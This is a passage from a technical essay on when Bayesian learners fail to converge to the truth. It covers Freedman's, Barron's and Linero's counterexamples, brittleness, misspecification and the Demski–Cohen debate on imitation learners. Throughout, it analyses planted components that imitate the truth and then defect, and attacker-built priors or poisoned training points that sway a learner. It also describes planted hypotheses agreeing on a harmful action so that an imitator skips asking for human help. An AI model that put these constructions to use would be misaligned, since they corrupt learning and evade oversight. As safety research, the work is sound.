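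*Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (Vovk, 2024) drops the assumption of absolute continuity but still gives no rate of convergence. Vovk considers two forecasters who agree about everything except two events. Each gives a different one of these events a probability of one in a million and rules out the other. Neither forecaster's distribution is absolutely continuous with respect to the other's, so Blackwell and Dubins's theorem does not apply. A gambler starts with one unit of play money against each forecaster and bets against each separately, at that forecaster's own odds. The gambler can bet so that, without ever going into debt, either the two forecasts of the whole future converge or the winnings against at least one forecaster grow without limit. Vovk knows of no finite-sample version of any such result about the whole future.

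For next-step forecasts, a finite version exists. Vovk (2018), in *Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability*, ties the sum of the divergences between two forecasters to the gambler's winnings. For yes-or-no data, it follows that

sum of squared differences between the two forecasts ≤ ln(money won against one) + ln(money won against the other)

where "money won" is the gambler's total, counting the initial unit. If neither total ever exceeds 1,000, the right side is at most 13.8, and the forecasts can differ by more than 0.1 on at most 1,381 steps. The inequality needs no assumption about what generates the data. But a waiting component can match an honest forecaster for any length of time and then disagree completely at one step, which adds only 1 to the sum.

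### Counting surprises in the economics of reputation

Economists have used the same finite counts to study how a firm builds a reputation. Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, describe a firm that meets a new customer each period. The firm chooses high or low effort, and the customer buys a customised or a standard product. High effort is costly, so the firm would choose low effort in a single meeting. The customer prefers the customised product only if the probability of high effort is above one half.

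Customers also give a small prior weight to the firm being a committed type, which always makes high effort. Suppose that weight is one in 1,000 and an ordinary firm imitates the committed type in every period. Whenever a customer expects high effort with probability one half or less and then sees it, the committed type's weight at least doubles, as the truth's weight did after a wrong guess. This can happen at most nine times. After that, every customer buys the customised product.

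Drew Fudenberg and David Levine proved the first general results, in 1989 for effort that customers can see and in 1992 for effort that they can judge only from noisy signals. The second proof used elaborate martingale techniques. *Simple bounds on the value of a reputation* (Gossner, 2011) replaced them with an argument based on KL divergence. While the firm imitates the committed type, the expected total divergence between the true distribution of signals and the customers' forecasts is at most ln(1 ÷ prior weight of the committed type). This is Solomonoff's bound with the committed type in place of the truth, and it also holds however much weight the customers give to other types.

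The bound on this count is much larger when customers see only a noisy signal of effort. Suppose they see a good signal two thirds of the time after high effort and one third of the time after low effort. The forecast of a customer who is undecided between high and low effort then diverges from a high-effort firm's signals by only 0.057, compared with 0.69 when effort is visible. With a prior weight of one in 1,000, the upper bound on the expected number of periods in which customers might choose the standard product rises from about 10 to about 122.

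The firm can afford to wait if it cares enough about later profits. With high effort, it earns 2 per period when it sells the customised product and nothing when it sells the standard one. If it values each period's profit at 99.9 per cent of the previous period's, its average equilibrium profit under Mailath and Samuelson's formula is at least 1.98 with visible effort and at least about 1.76 with noisy signals. At 99 per cent, these lower bounds fall to 1.80 and zero. The zero bound is uninformative because the firm's profit in this game is never negative.

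The imitating firm resembles a planted component. The bound shows how quickly customers come to trust the firm, but it doesn't protect them when the firm stops imitating. If signals are noisy, the firm can occasionally lower its effort without being discovered immediately. Martin Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson proved that if customers can eventually identify any fixed behaviour from the frequencies of the signals, they eventually learn that the firm is ordinary. Reputations are therefore temporary under these conditions, but the theorem gives no limit on how long customers take to find out.

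Customers may also fail to learn because of their own choices. In another game that Mailath and Samuelson describe, a customer first decides whether to buy, and if the customer doesn't buy, nobody learns anything about the firm's effort. This game has an equilibrium in which nobody ever buys, even though everyone gives the committed type positive weight. These customers are like an agent with a dogmatic prior, whose trigger rate r is zero because it never tests its belief.

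### Agreement about the data, disagreement about their meaning

Two learners can end up making identical predictions about the data and still disagree about what the data mean. Daron Acemoglu, Victor Chernozhukov and Muhamet Yildiz showed in *Fragility of Asymptotic Agreement Under Bayesian Learning* (2016) that slight uncertainty about how signals relate to a hidden state can be enough to cause this disagreement.

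Suppose a machine is either type A or type B, and two learners each start with a 50 per cent probability that it is type A. Both believe that type A mostly prints yes and type B mostly prints no, at the same rate, which neither learner knows exactly. One learner is 99 per cent sure that this rate is within 0.01 of 0.70, and the other is equally sure that it is within 0.01 of 0.75. Each spreads the remaining 1 per cent evenly over all rates from 0 to 1.

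If the machine prints yes 70 per cent of the time in the long run, the first learner finds this about 4,950 times as likely under A as under B and becomes 99.98 per cent sure of A. For the second learner, the result is outside the expected range for both types and equally unlikely under each, so this learner stays 50 per cent sure of A however much data it sees. Reducing the 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent does not bring the second learner closer to the first.

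Acemoglu and colleagues found that a little uncertainty leads to only a little disagreement if the probability learners give to a rate falls off quickly as it gets further from the expected one, as in a normal distribution. If the probability falls off slowly, as in a Pareto distribution, disagreement can remain large even as the uncertainty shrinks towards zero.

This does not contradict Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, because the machine's type is not an event in the data. Both learners forecast yes with probability 0.70 at every future print. If the machine printed its type at step one million, the type would be part of the data and the theorem would cover it. The learners would agree after that print, but just before it one would give A a probability of 99.98 per cent and the other 50 per cent.

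## Can data favour the wrong component even when the truth is in the class?

The two learners in Acemoglu and colleagues' example disagreed about the machine's type, but both forecast its prints correctly. In a large enough class, a Bayesian learner can do much worse and become almost certain of a badly wrong hypothesis, even when it receives independent data from a fixed truth and its hypotheses include some arbitrarily close to that truth.

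### Doob's theorem

A theorem Joseph Doob proved in 1949 seems to rule this out. If a hypothesis is drawn at random from the prior, and independent data are then drawn from that hypothesis, the posterior weight concentrates around it with probability 1.

*A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (2018) gives the full proof. The posterior weight of any set of hypotheses is a martingale, because the truth is drawn from the prior, and so it converges. Infinitely many independent observations reveal the exact frequency of every outcome, which identifies the hypothesis that generated them. The limit is therefore 1 if the set contains that hypothesis and 0 otherwise. The last step can fail when the observations follow different distributions, and *Remarks on consistency of posterior distributions* (2008) gives an example.

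In Doob's theorem, "with probability 1" covers the draw of the truth as well as the draw of the data. The theorem therefore allows exceptions, provided their combined prior weight is zero. Bariletto, Flores and Walker (2025), in *Posterior Consistency in Parametric Models via a Tighter Notion of Identifiability*, point out that it does not identify these exceptional truths or show how many there are. Barron, Schervish and Wasserman (1999), in *The Consistency of Posterior Distributions in Nonparametric Problems*, give the extreme case of a prior that puts all its weight on a single density. Doob's theorem holds for this prior, but the posterior is wrong for every other truth. Because the prior determines which truths count as negligible, a learner cannot use the theorem to detect a bad prior.

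The exceptions are harmless in simple problems. Diaconis and Freedman (1986), in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, note that a learner tossing a coin finds its bias if and only if the prior gives positive weight to every interval around that bias. The same holds for dice. The exceptions start to matter when there are infinitely many possible outcomes.

The exceptions have a combined prior weight of zero, so a truth with positive prior weight cannot be one of them. Bengio and colleagues' result that the truth wins in a countable class follows from this. Each failure below requires a class in which the exact truth has prior weight w = 0 and the prior only covers hypotheses near it. Solomonoff's bound on the total error doesn't help in such a class either, because ln(1 ÷ w) is infinite.

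### Freedman's integers

David Freedman published the best-known early counterexample in 1963. A source prints positive integers, and the true probability of k is 1/4 × (3/4)^(k−1). Freedman constructed a prior that gives positive weight to every neighbourhood of this distribution. The posterior nevertheless converges, with probability 1, to a different distribution, in which k has probability 3/4 × (1/4)^(k−1).

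A simplified example shows how this can happen, using a device from Freedman's 1965 paper, which Kleijn describes. The prior gives half its weight to the false distribution and spreads the other half over components numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Component k matches the truth except that it gives the number k zero probability. Component 50 is almost indistinguishable from the truth, which produces a 50 about once in 5 million times. Every neighbourhood of the truth, however small, contains all the components from some number on. But every number eventually appears, and when k appears, component k drops to zero weight.

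After 1,000 prints, the numbers 1 to 14 have all appeared with a probability of about 99.7 per cent, in which case only components from 15 upwards remain. The false distribution has a divergence of 2.2 nats per print, so its likelihood is now lower than the truth's by a factor of about e^2,197. With ordinary prior weights, such as 1/2^k, the remaining components would still have far more posterior weight than the false distribution. If component k instead has a prior weight proportional to e^(−2^k), component 15 starts at about e^(−32,768) and the later ones start far lower. The false distribution then has more than e^30,000 times the posterior weight of the remaining components. This ratio keeps growing with the number of prints, n, because the exponent in the remaining components' prior weight grows roughly as n^2.4, while the false distribution's log-likelihood falls behind the truth's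 only in proportion to n.

The false distribution is wrong at every step, and data normally remove such hypotheses first. Here the data favour it because the good approximations disappear faster than it loses weight. Schwartz's KL support condition fails because every component near the truth gives probability zero to something that happens, which makes its KL divergence from the truth infinite.

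Some statisticians objected that nobody could build Freedman's prior without already knowing the truth. Freedman's 1965 paper answered them by showing that, among all pairs of a truth and a prior on the integers, those for which the posterior converges to the truth form a "meagre" set, which topologists treat as negligible. Kleijn concludes only that a condition on the prior was missing, and notes that Schwartz had already found one. According to Diaconis and Freedman, one can still approximate any prior on the integers by another that is consistent at every truth. To do this, one specifies beliefs about the probabilities of the first few integers freely, then gives each later integer in turn a random fraction of the probability that remains.

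### An estimate that never settles

Diaconis and Freedman concede that Freedman built the 1963 priors "with malice aforethought", so they looked for failures among priors that working Bayesians had recommended.

Their main example is a measurement problem. Each measurement is an unknown centre plus random noise, and the learner knows only that the noise is symmetric around zero. The learner's prior for the noise distribution is a Dirichlet process, a standard prior that scatters distributions around a central guess, here the Cauchy distribution, which is bell-shaped with very heavy tails.

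A distribution drawn from a Dirichlet process always puts all its probability on a countable set of values, so it produces repeats. Measurements on a continuous scale never repeat exactly, so the learner treats each one as a fresh draw from the Cauchy guess. For some kinds of noise, it keeps estimating the centre as if the noise were Cauchy, no matter how much data arrives.

Diaconis and Freedman explain the result with noise that takes only two values, which they then smooth into a continuous density. Let the true centre be 0 and the noise be +2 or −2 with equal probability. Under the Cauchy guess, the weight of a possible centre θ after n measurements is roughly e^(−n × H(θ)), where

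H(θ) = the average of ln(1 + (x − θ)²) over the measurements x

H is ln 5 at the true centre and has its lowest value, ln 4, at +1.73 and −1.73. On average, each measurement therefore multiplies the odds of those two points against the true centre by about 5/4, and after 100 measurements the odds are around 5 billion to one. Which of the two points leads depends on whether +2 or −2 has come up more often. One extra +2 multiplies the odds of +1.73 over −1.73 by about 14, so the estimate keeps jumping between the two.

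For a suitable smooth noise density with three peaks, the Bayesian estimate is provably close to either one wrong value or its mirror image, each with probability near one half. The ordinary mean or median of the same measurements would be close to the centre. The Bayesian estimate is also close to the centre if the noise density has a single peak and falls steadily on both sides.

KL support fails here too. Barron and colleagues explain that this prior gives positive weight to distributions that resemble the truth at a coarse resolution, but none to those within a finite KL divergence of it. Diaconis and Freedman warn that in problems with many unknowns "the prior can swamp the data, no matter how much data you have". They suggest simulating data from various possible truths before using a prior, to see where the posterior ends up. This test would reveal the failure in the three-peaked case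 only if someone thought to simulate that case.

### When the tail of a prior decides the answer

*A Simple Example of Bayesian Nonparametric Inconsistency* (Linero, 2026) describes an even simpler failure. A learner estimates an unknown continuous distribution, starting from a guess. The learner again uses a Dirichlet process, where a number α sets the strength of the guess, measured in imaginary observations. After N real observations, the guess has a share of α ÷ (α + N) in the estimate and the data have the rest. If α is fixed, the guess's share approaches zero as N grows.

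The analyst in Linero's case did not know how much to trust the guess, and so put a prior on α to learn it from the data. A Dirichlet process produces few repeats only when α is large, so the absence of repeats in continuous data counts as evidence for a larger α. Every new observation strengthens this evidence, whether or not the guess is good. Only the prior on α counteracts it, and the outcome depends on how quickly that prior's density falls at large values.

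Linero's formulas for the most probable α give the following shares:

| Prior on α | Most probable α | Guess's share at N = 100 | At N = 10,000 | At N = 1,000,000 | The posterior converges on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-normal, scale 1 | √N | 9% | 1% | 0.1% | the truth |
| Exponential, rate 1 | 0.47 × N | 32% | 32% | 32% | a blend of guess and truth |
| Half-Cauchy | N² ÷ 4 | 96% | 99.96% | 99.9996% | the guess |

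A vaguer prior makes the problem worse. If the exponential prior has rate 0.1, and so a mean of 10 instead of 1, the wrong guess keeps 66 per cent of the probability however much data arrives. With the half-Cauchy prior, which analysts often choose to express ignorance, the learner is more certain of a wrong guess after a million observations than after 100.

All three priors give positive weight to every coarse neighbourhood of the truth, but none has KL support, because the hypotheses are discrete and the truth is continuous. The half-normal case succeeds even without KL support. One remedy Linero mentions is to smooth each distribution drawn from the Dirichlet process, which removes the conflict with continuous data. Another is to choose α by how well the resulting estimate predicts held-out observations.

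### Barron's oscillating densities

KL support would have prevented each of these failures, but in 1988 Andrew Barron found another that can occur even with KL support. Barron and colleagues give the proof.

The observations are numbers between 0 and 1, and the truth is the uniform density. Half the prior weight goes to a smooth family of densities indexed by their KL divergence θ from the truth. The prior density on θ is proportional to e^(−1/θ), which is extremely small near θ = 0 but positive for every θ > 0, so the truth is in the prior's KL support.

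The other half goes to oscillating densities, arranged in levels. Level N divides the interval into 2N² equal cells, and each of its densities is 2 on half of the cells and 0 on the others. The level's total weight is proportional to 1/N² and is shared equally among all possible choices of cells. There are two choices at level 1, 70 at level 2 and about 9 × 10^58 at level 10.

Each pattern is badly wrong, since it rules out half the interval. The probability that a particular pattern includes all n observations is only 1/2^n. But the prior contains so many patterns that some fit any sample. Suppose ten observations fall in ten different cells at level 10. About one pattern in 1,300 includes all ten cells, and each of those gives the sample 1,024 times the density that the truth gives it, so the level as a whole keeps 79 per cent of its weight relative to the truth.

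The same cancellation happens with larger samples:

1. A pattern that fits n observations has a likelihood 2^n times the truth's.
2. At levels well above n, about one pattern in 2^n fits, so these levels lose almost nothing. Levels from n upwards hold roughly 1/n of the oscillating half's weight. Barron and colleagues show that, once n is large enough, the prior weight of the oscillating half times its likelihood relative to the truth is at least 0.04/n, whatever the sample.
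3. In the smooth half, densities very close to the truth have almost no prior weight, and those further away lose weight to the data. The best compromise is at θ = 1/√n, where the two penalties multiply to e^(−2√n).
4. A random term also affects the smooth half. It depends on a running total of the observations after each has been converted to a standard normal score. When the total is zero or negative, which happens infinitely often, the smooth half's corresponding product is at most 3.4 × e^(−2√n).

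At such moments, the odds in favour of the oscillating half are at least 59,000 to 1 after 100 observations and 7 trillion to 1 after 400. So with probability 1, its posterior weight comes arbitrarily close to 1 infinitely often.

Schwartz's theorem does not apply here because the tests it requires limit the number of distinguishable alternatives, and this example has too many. Barron and colleagues restore consistency by requiring the prior weight of very rough densities to be exponentially small. Walker's condition, that the square roots of the prior weights have a finite sum, would also exclude this prior. At level 10 alone, the square roots add up to more than 10^28.

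The damage depends on how the learner predicts. At each level the patterns average to the uniform density, so a mixture can forecast well even with almost all its weight on wrong components. By the dominance argument, the bound of 0.04/n limits the mixture's expected total divergence from the truth to about 17 nats over the first million observations. A learner that follows a single oscillating component does far worse, because it treats half the possible next observations as impossible, and one of those occurs half the time.

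### How much the prior has to know

Barron's failure occurs only when the prior fits the truth very closely. Bariletto and Walker show that the posterior fails only when the true density is uniform, and converges to the truth for every other density in the class. They then examine what any failure of this kind requires, assuming KL support. Their result covers models, including Barron's, in which the posterior does not concentrate on hypotheses whose likelihood exceeds the truth's by more than some fixed exponential factor.

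In such a model, the posterior can fail only if it repeatedly favours hypotheses that fit the sample better than the truth by a factor of about e^(γn), for some positive γ. The prior weight of those hypotheses must then repeatedly be close to e^(−γn). If it were exponentially smaller, their better fit could not make up for it. It cannot stay exponentially larger, because the product of weight and fit would then grow exponentially, but the expected likelihood ratio of a hypothesis to the truth is at most 1. In Barron's example γ is ln 2, since the patterns that fit have 2^n times the truth's likelihood and about 1/2^n of the weight.

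The likelihood ratio contains the unknown truth, and Bariletto and Walker argue that nobody could arrange this match without knowing the truth precisely and designing a prior to exploit it. They therefore do not regard such failures as a practical concern. Bariletto, Flores and Walker studied a family of wave-shaped densities that supports this view. The family also contains rapid oscillations that imitate the uniform density, but very mild limits on the prior weight of the fastest waves are enough to ensure consistency.

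This is good evidence about priors that people choose in good faith. It does not cover Linero's case, where KL support fails. Bariletto and Walker also acknowledge that their theorem excludes some widely used models, such as nonparametric mixtures.

They do not consider an attacker, but their argument appears to offer little reassurance against one, because whoever supplies the training data may know exactly what distribution it comes from. If so, the attacker can use Barron's construction for any continuous true distribution on a line. The attacker divides the range into cells of equal probability, and each pattern doubles the true density on half of the cells and sets it to zero on the rest.

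The attacker must know the truth very precisely. If the attacker builds the patterns around a distribution with divergence d from the truth, the patterns lose an extra factor of e^(−nd) after n observations. A smooth half centred on the truth, with Barron's thin prior, overtakes them after about 4 ÷ d² observations. For d = 0.001 that is about 4 million, so a slightly mistaken attacker can delay learning but not prevent it.

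Giving the exact truth a positive prior weight also defeats the attack eventually, but the attacker can make this slow. Suppose all the planted weight is at level one million, with 2 trillion cells. The data count against these patterns only when several observations share a cell less often than the patterns predict. It then takes about 9.5 million observations on average to cut the planted-to-true ratio by a factor of 1,000.

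An attacker who knows the truth exactly could more simply plant a component that copies it until a trigger appears and then departs from it. Linero's failure does not require that knowledge. If an attacker could choose both the guess and a heavy-tailed prior on α, the learner would stay at the guess for any continuous truth, provided the guess gave positive density to the data.

### Small changes that reverse a conclusion

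These failures all concern a fixed prior and unlimited data. In *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2015) instead asked how much a conclusion from given data can change if the prior or the hypotheses change slightly. They found that arbitrarily small changes can reverse the conclusion, and called this brittleness.

They use "small" in two senses. In the first, the new version of each hypothesis must lie within a small total variation or Prokhorov distance of the old one. Prokhorov distance also treats outcomes as close when their values are close. In the second, two priors count as close if they agree on a finite number of moments of the unknown distribution (its mean, the average of its square and so on).

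Their simplest example has one observation, at 0.5, and hypotheses indexed by θ between 0 and 1, with a uniform prior. Hypotheses with θ near 1 put most of their probability on outcomes near 1, and those with θ near 0 put most of it on outcomes near 0. By symmetry, the learner expects a mean of 1/2. We then divide the density of every hypothesis with θ below 0.999 by a billion, but only in a very narrow gap around 0.5. This moves almost no probability, so each hypothesis stays very close to its original in total variation distance. But the observation falls in the gap, so the changed hypotheses lose 20.7 nats of log-odds relative to the rest. The hypotheses above 0.999 started with 0.1 per cent of the weight and now hold about 99.9 per cent, and the expected mean rises to nearly 1. The mirror-image change would bring it close to 0.

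Total variation limits how much probability a change can move, but it does not limit how much log-odds a single observation can add.

Agreement about moments protects no better when measurements are precise enough. The longer companion paper, *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2018), considers an unknown distribution on the interval from 0 to 1, with a prescribed prior on its first k moments. As measurements become exact, the posterior estimate of the mean can come arbitrarily close to 0 or to 1, for any k and any number of observations.

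However, the precision required can be impractically fine. The shorter paper gives a formula for a single observation. If the prior prescribes only the mean, the formula guarantees that the estimate can reach 0.9 when the measurement is precise to within about one millionth. If the prior prescribes ten moments, the guarantee requires a precision of about 10^-44. Owhadi and colleagues accept that prescribing enough moments removes this kind of brittleness at a fixed precision.

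They also answer two objections. The first is that the worst priors depend on the data, as the gap at 0.5 does. They reply that this is true of every worst-case comparison of priors, so accepting the objection would mean rejecting the whole field of robust Bayesian analysis. The second is that such priors look unrealistic because they make the observed data so improbable. In response, they limit how much the probability of the data can differ between hypotheses. In their example, each hypothesis must give every observation a probability within a factor of 1.01 of a reference value. An estimate that could be at most 0.5 before the data can still reach 0.88 after 100 observations and 0.99995 after 500. If the hypotheses all gave the data the same probability, the estimate would be stable, but the learner could not learn from the data.

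They concede that worst-case bounds are not the only measure of robustness. One could instead ask how often two priors would lead to different conclusions on unseen data. By this standard, the gap is much less alarming. If it covers a thousandth of the interval and the truth is uniform, one observation in a thousand falls into it on average, so it acts like a trigger with r = 0.001. But an attacker who also controls one training example can place it in the gap and shift the odds by a factor of a billion.

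Small changes to the prior can also help the learner. Owhadi and colleagues take a prior whose hypotheses all lie some distance from the truth, and move a share ε of its weight to the truth. The total variation distance between the two priors is at most ε, yet the posterior now converges on the truth, which it could not do under the original prior.

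## What happens when no hypothesis is exactly true?

Moving a little prior weight to the true hypothesis repairs a bad prior only if someone can write that hypothesis down, and nobody can for most of what an AI system has to predict. The world contains the learner itself and other systems of similar complexity, and a hypothesis small enough for the learner to compute cannot describe all of that exactly. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives the example of two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that does well against everything in the class may not belong to it. If it doesn't, at least one of the players faces an opponent that none of their hypotheses describes.

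### The closest hypothesis gains the weight

When no hypothesis is exactly true, and components A and B have KL divergences d_A and d_B from the truth, each observation adds d_B − d_A on average to the log-odds of A over B. The weight therefore tends to go to the hypothesis with the smallest divergence. Berk (1966) proved an early version of this result in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, extended it to very large classes and gave a rate. The rate depends on the prior mass near the closest hypothesis and on the complexity of the class, much as in Ghosal and colleagues' contraction theorem.

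The hypothesis closest to the truth may be a planted one. Suppose the machine prints yes 75 per cent of the time. The best honest hypothesis, meaning one that never defects, gives yes a probability of 0.70, and a planted component gives it 0.7044 until it defects. Their divergences from the truth are 0.0062 and 0.0052 nats, so each print adds an average of about 0.001 nats to the planted component's log-odds against the honest hypothesis. Over 10,000 prints this adds up to about 10 nats, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000. Chance makes little difference, because the standard deviation of the total is only 0.9 nats.

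When no hypothesis is exactly true, the data strengthen a planted component until it defects, whereas good data left its odds against the truth unchanged when the truth was in the class. Only a large defection can undo that gain. If the planted component gives yes a probability of 0.01 at print 10,001 and a yes appears, it loses 4.2 nats but still has more than 300 times the weight of an honest hypothesis that started with equal weight.

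| Prints before the first defection | Factor gained by the planted component | Probability it must give to a yes for one error to cancel the gain | Defections at 0.01 needed to cancel it, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.7 | 0.26 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 22,000 | 0.00003 | 4 |
| 100,000 | 3 × 10^43 | 3 × 10^-44 | 35 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 × 10^434 | 4 × 10^-435 | 347 |

A component that defects with complete certainty still drops to zero weight at its first error, but one that hedges slightly can defect repeatedly. It loses an average of 2.9 nats with each defection at 0.01 and regains them in about 2,900 ordinary prints. If it defects once in 5,000 prints, it defects 200 times in a million prints and keeps gaining weight relative to the honest hypothesis.

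Solomonoff's bound on the total error no longer rules this out, because the honest hypothesis falls behind the truth at every step. The limit on the mixture's expected total divergence becomes

n × (divergence of the honest hypothesis) + ln(1 ÷ its prior weight)

and the first term grows forever. Over a million prints it is about 6,200 nats. The planted component's ordinary predictions use up 5,200 of these, and the remaining 1,000 leave room for some 350 defections.

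### When the closest hypothesis does not win

Two hypotheses can be equally close to the truth. If the machine is a fair coin and the class contains only High (0.75) and Low (0.25), every yes adds 1.1 nats to High's log-odds and every no subtracts the same amount, so the log-odds wander without settling. After 10,000 prints they are typically about 110 nats from zero, which makes the learner almost certain of a wrong hypothesis. As the prints continue, the hypothesis it favors changes infinitely often. Berk gives an example in which the posterior never converges in any sense, although its weight stays among the closest hypotheses.

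A unique closest hypothesis is less protected against bad luck than a true hypothesis. Ville's inequality relied on each observation multiplying a rival's ratio to the truth by 1 on average. If the true rate of yes is 0.6, High is closer to the truth than Low. A yes divides Low's ratio to High by 3 and a no multiplies it by 3, so the average multiplier is 0.6 ÷ 3 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.4. The chance that this ratio ever reaches 1,000 times its starting value is about 6 per cent, whereas Ville's inequality would limit it to 0.1 per cent if High were true.

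For this reason, Kleijn and van der Vaart need a stricter complexity condition than the theorem for realizable classes. The rivals must fall into a limited number of groups, and for each group, the likelihood ratio raised to some power between 0 and 1 must have an expected value safely below 1. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) shows through examples that prior weight near the closest hypothesis is not enough on its own.

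Grünwald and Langford (2004) proved in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* that the failure can last forever in a simple task. A learner has to label each input 0 or 1 using one good classifier and infinitely many bad ones. Each classifier outputs the value of a different input feature. The good classifier is wrong 20 per cent of the time, at random. Every bad classifier is correct on "easy" inputs and guesses independently on "hard" ones, so if 70 per cent of inputs are hard, each bad classifier is wrong 35 per cent of the time.

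To apply Bayes' rule, the learner turns each classifier into a probability model by assuming that it errs at one fixed rate on all inputs. This is a common assumption, and here it is false. After 10,000 examples:

1. About 7,000 of them were hard. A given bad classifier got all of these right with probability 1/2^7,000, so the first one with a perfect record appears at around number 2^7,000 in the list.
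2. The prior falls slowly along the list, roughly as 1/k for classifier k. The perfect record therefore costs about 7,000 bits of prior weight.
3. The good classifier made about 2,000 errors, and under the fixed-rate model these cost it about 7,200 bits of likelihood.

The bad classifier is ahead by roughly 200 bits. It will soon fail on a new hard input, but by then another classifier further down the list will have fit every input so far. The learner therefore always follows a classifier that fits all the past data but is wrong on 35 per cent of new inputs.

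The construction works for the mixture, the MAP learner and a standard form of MDL, and it can raise their error rate to nearly half the binary entropy of the best classifier's error rate. Binary entropy is the average number of bits needed to record whether each answer was wrong. Grünwald and Langford also prove that the mixture's long-run average error rate cannot exceed the full binary entropy.

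| Error rate of the best classifier | Rate the construction can approach | Proved ceiling for the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.0% | 8.1% |
| 5% | 14.3% | 28.6% |
| 20% | 36.1% | 72.2% |

The good classifier has positive prior weight and is the closest hypothesis to the truth. In a countable class with independent data, a true hypothesis with positive prior weight would have come to dominate the posterior. The data contain enough information to avoid the failure, since Grünwald and Langford show that a learner with the same prior approaches the best classifier's performance when it minimises a standard bound on the error rate.

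### An easy half that spoils the fit

That classification problem is artificial. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, looked for the same failure in ordinary regression, where a learner fits a curve to points. For each point they tossed a fair coin. On heads, they drew x uniformly from −1 to 1 and set y to zero plus random noise. On tails, they put the point at (0, 0). The best curve is the flat line y = 0, and the learner gave substantial prior weight to the model that contains it. The learner could also use more complex polynomials, in one experiment up to degree 50. It assumed the noise was equally strong everywhere.

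The points at (0, 0) ruin the result even though they lie exactly on the right line. When Grünwald and van Ommen trained the same learner only on the noisy half of the points, it did very well. With both halves, the posterior moved to more and more complex polynomials as the sample grew, and their predictions had large squared errors. With 100 points, the fitted curve swung visibly away from the flat line. With a single large model of fixed size, the learner eventually recovered, but it needed far more data than a correct model would. Standard alternatives, including cross-validation, also had serious problems.

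The mixture predicted better than any of its members when scored by the logarithm of the probability it gave to each outcome. Many curves that pass near (0, 0) agree there and disagree elsewhere, so their averaged predictions have a narrow spread at zero and a wider one away from it, like the real data. No single hypothesis in the class has that shape. Dominance guarantees a good logarithmic score, but here that score came from weight on hypotheses that were bad at the learner's intended task.

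These are simulations and not a proof, and Grünwald and van Ommen leave open how often real data behave this way.

### What a lower learning rate changes

They repair this by raising the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate, before multiplying it by the prior. At η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and at η = 0 the data have no effect. Their method, SafeBayes, chooses η by checking how well the resulting posteriors would have predicted each point from the earlier ones. On the 100 points, SafeBayes chose an η of about 0.4, and its curve stayed close to the flat line. Putting a prior on η and learning it by Bayes' rule did not work, because η stayed too high.

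The example of High and Low shows why a lower η can help. When the true rate of yes is 0.6 and η is 0.369, each no multiplies the ratio of Low's weight to High's by 1.5 instead of 3, and each yes divides it by 1.5. The expected multiplier is 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 ÷ 1.5 = 1, so Ville's inequality holds again for the adjusted weights.

The cost is slower learning. Every step in the log-odds shrinks by the factor η, and the basic rate formula becomes

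n ≈ (ln(m ÷ w) + ln(1 ÷ t)) ÷ (η × d)

At η = 0.4, a planted component takes two and a half times as long to lose its weight. The earlier example, with prior odds of 2^20 to 1 and d = 0.01, needs about 5,200 observations on average instead of 2,080.

Tempering also slows the gains of a planted component that predicts better than the honest hypothesis. Over 10,000 prints with an advantage of 0.001 nats per print, its odds rise by a factor of 55 instead of 22,000. If the prior favoured the honest hypothesis by 1,000 to 1, the planted component would overtake it after about 17,300 prints instead of 6,900. But η reduces the log-odds lost in a defection by the same factor, so the component can still defect as often as once in about 2,900 prints without a net fall in its odds. Tempering makes the prior's influence last longer, which helps only if the prior favoured the honest hypothesis.

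### Can an imitator's hypotheses be good enough?

Abram Demski and Michael Cohen argued in 2021 about whether the lack of an exactly true hypothesis matters for a learner that only imitates a person. Cohen's imitation learner keeps the hypotheses with the most weight and asks the person for help when those hypotheses disagree. Its guarantee holds only if the true hypothesis stays among those it keeps. Demski, who wrote *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, objected that "no realistic hypothesis has all the answers". An exact copy of the person would have to be among the candidates, and even a highly simplified brain with 100 neurons, each in one of ten states, has 10^100 configurations.

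In Demski's example, a woman called Sally has opinions about flowers, butter, salt and much else, none of which one could predict from the others. An honest hypothesis, Ted, predicts her opinions about flowers well, and a planted one, Jerry, predicts her opinions about butter well. Butter then becomes a large part of Sally's life. If Jerry gives each of 20 remarks about butter a probability of 0.9 and Ted gives each 0.5, Jerry's odds over Ted rise by a factor of about 127,000. A learner that drops every hypothesis below 0.01 per cent of the weight, one of the rules Demski considers, would drop Ted. If all the remaining hypotheses are planted, they can agree on a harmful action, and the learner will not ask for help.

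Cohen answered that imitation avoids the worst of the problem, because the imitator can be bigger than the person it models and does not have to describe the whole world or the computer it runs on. Cohen called the assumption that some hypothesis is exactly true realistic in theory, but conceded that nobody could compute every hypothesis simpler than a human brain in practice. Demski was not persuaded that the imitator can leave out its own computer, since its requests for help affect the person it is modelling. Cohen thought this influence was too small to stop the imitator from finding a good model.

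Cohen also held that some honest hypothesis will be the best one at the end of any finite run. A hypothesis seldom recovers from a tiny weight, so the eventual best one cannot have fallen very far, and the learner can set its threshold low enough to keep it. Demski replied that there may be no single best hypothesis and that the lead can keep changing forever. The tied coins support Demski's reply. In about a third of runs of 10,000 prints, the final leader had at some point been behind by more than 10^23 to 1. A threshold that low would keep an enormous number of hypotheses, which would hardly ever all agree.

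Cohen's better argument is that for every planted hypothesis that contains information about butter, there should be an honest one that contains the same information. Data about butter then raise the weights of both by the same factor, so the ratio of planted to honest weight stays as the prior set it. Demski found this a new way of looking at the problem and did not settle on an answer.

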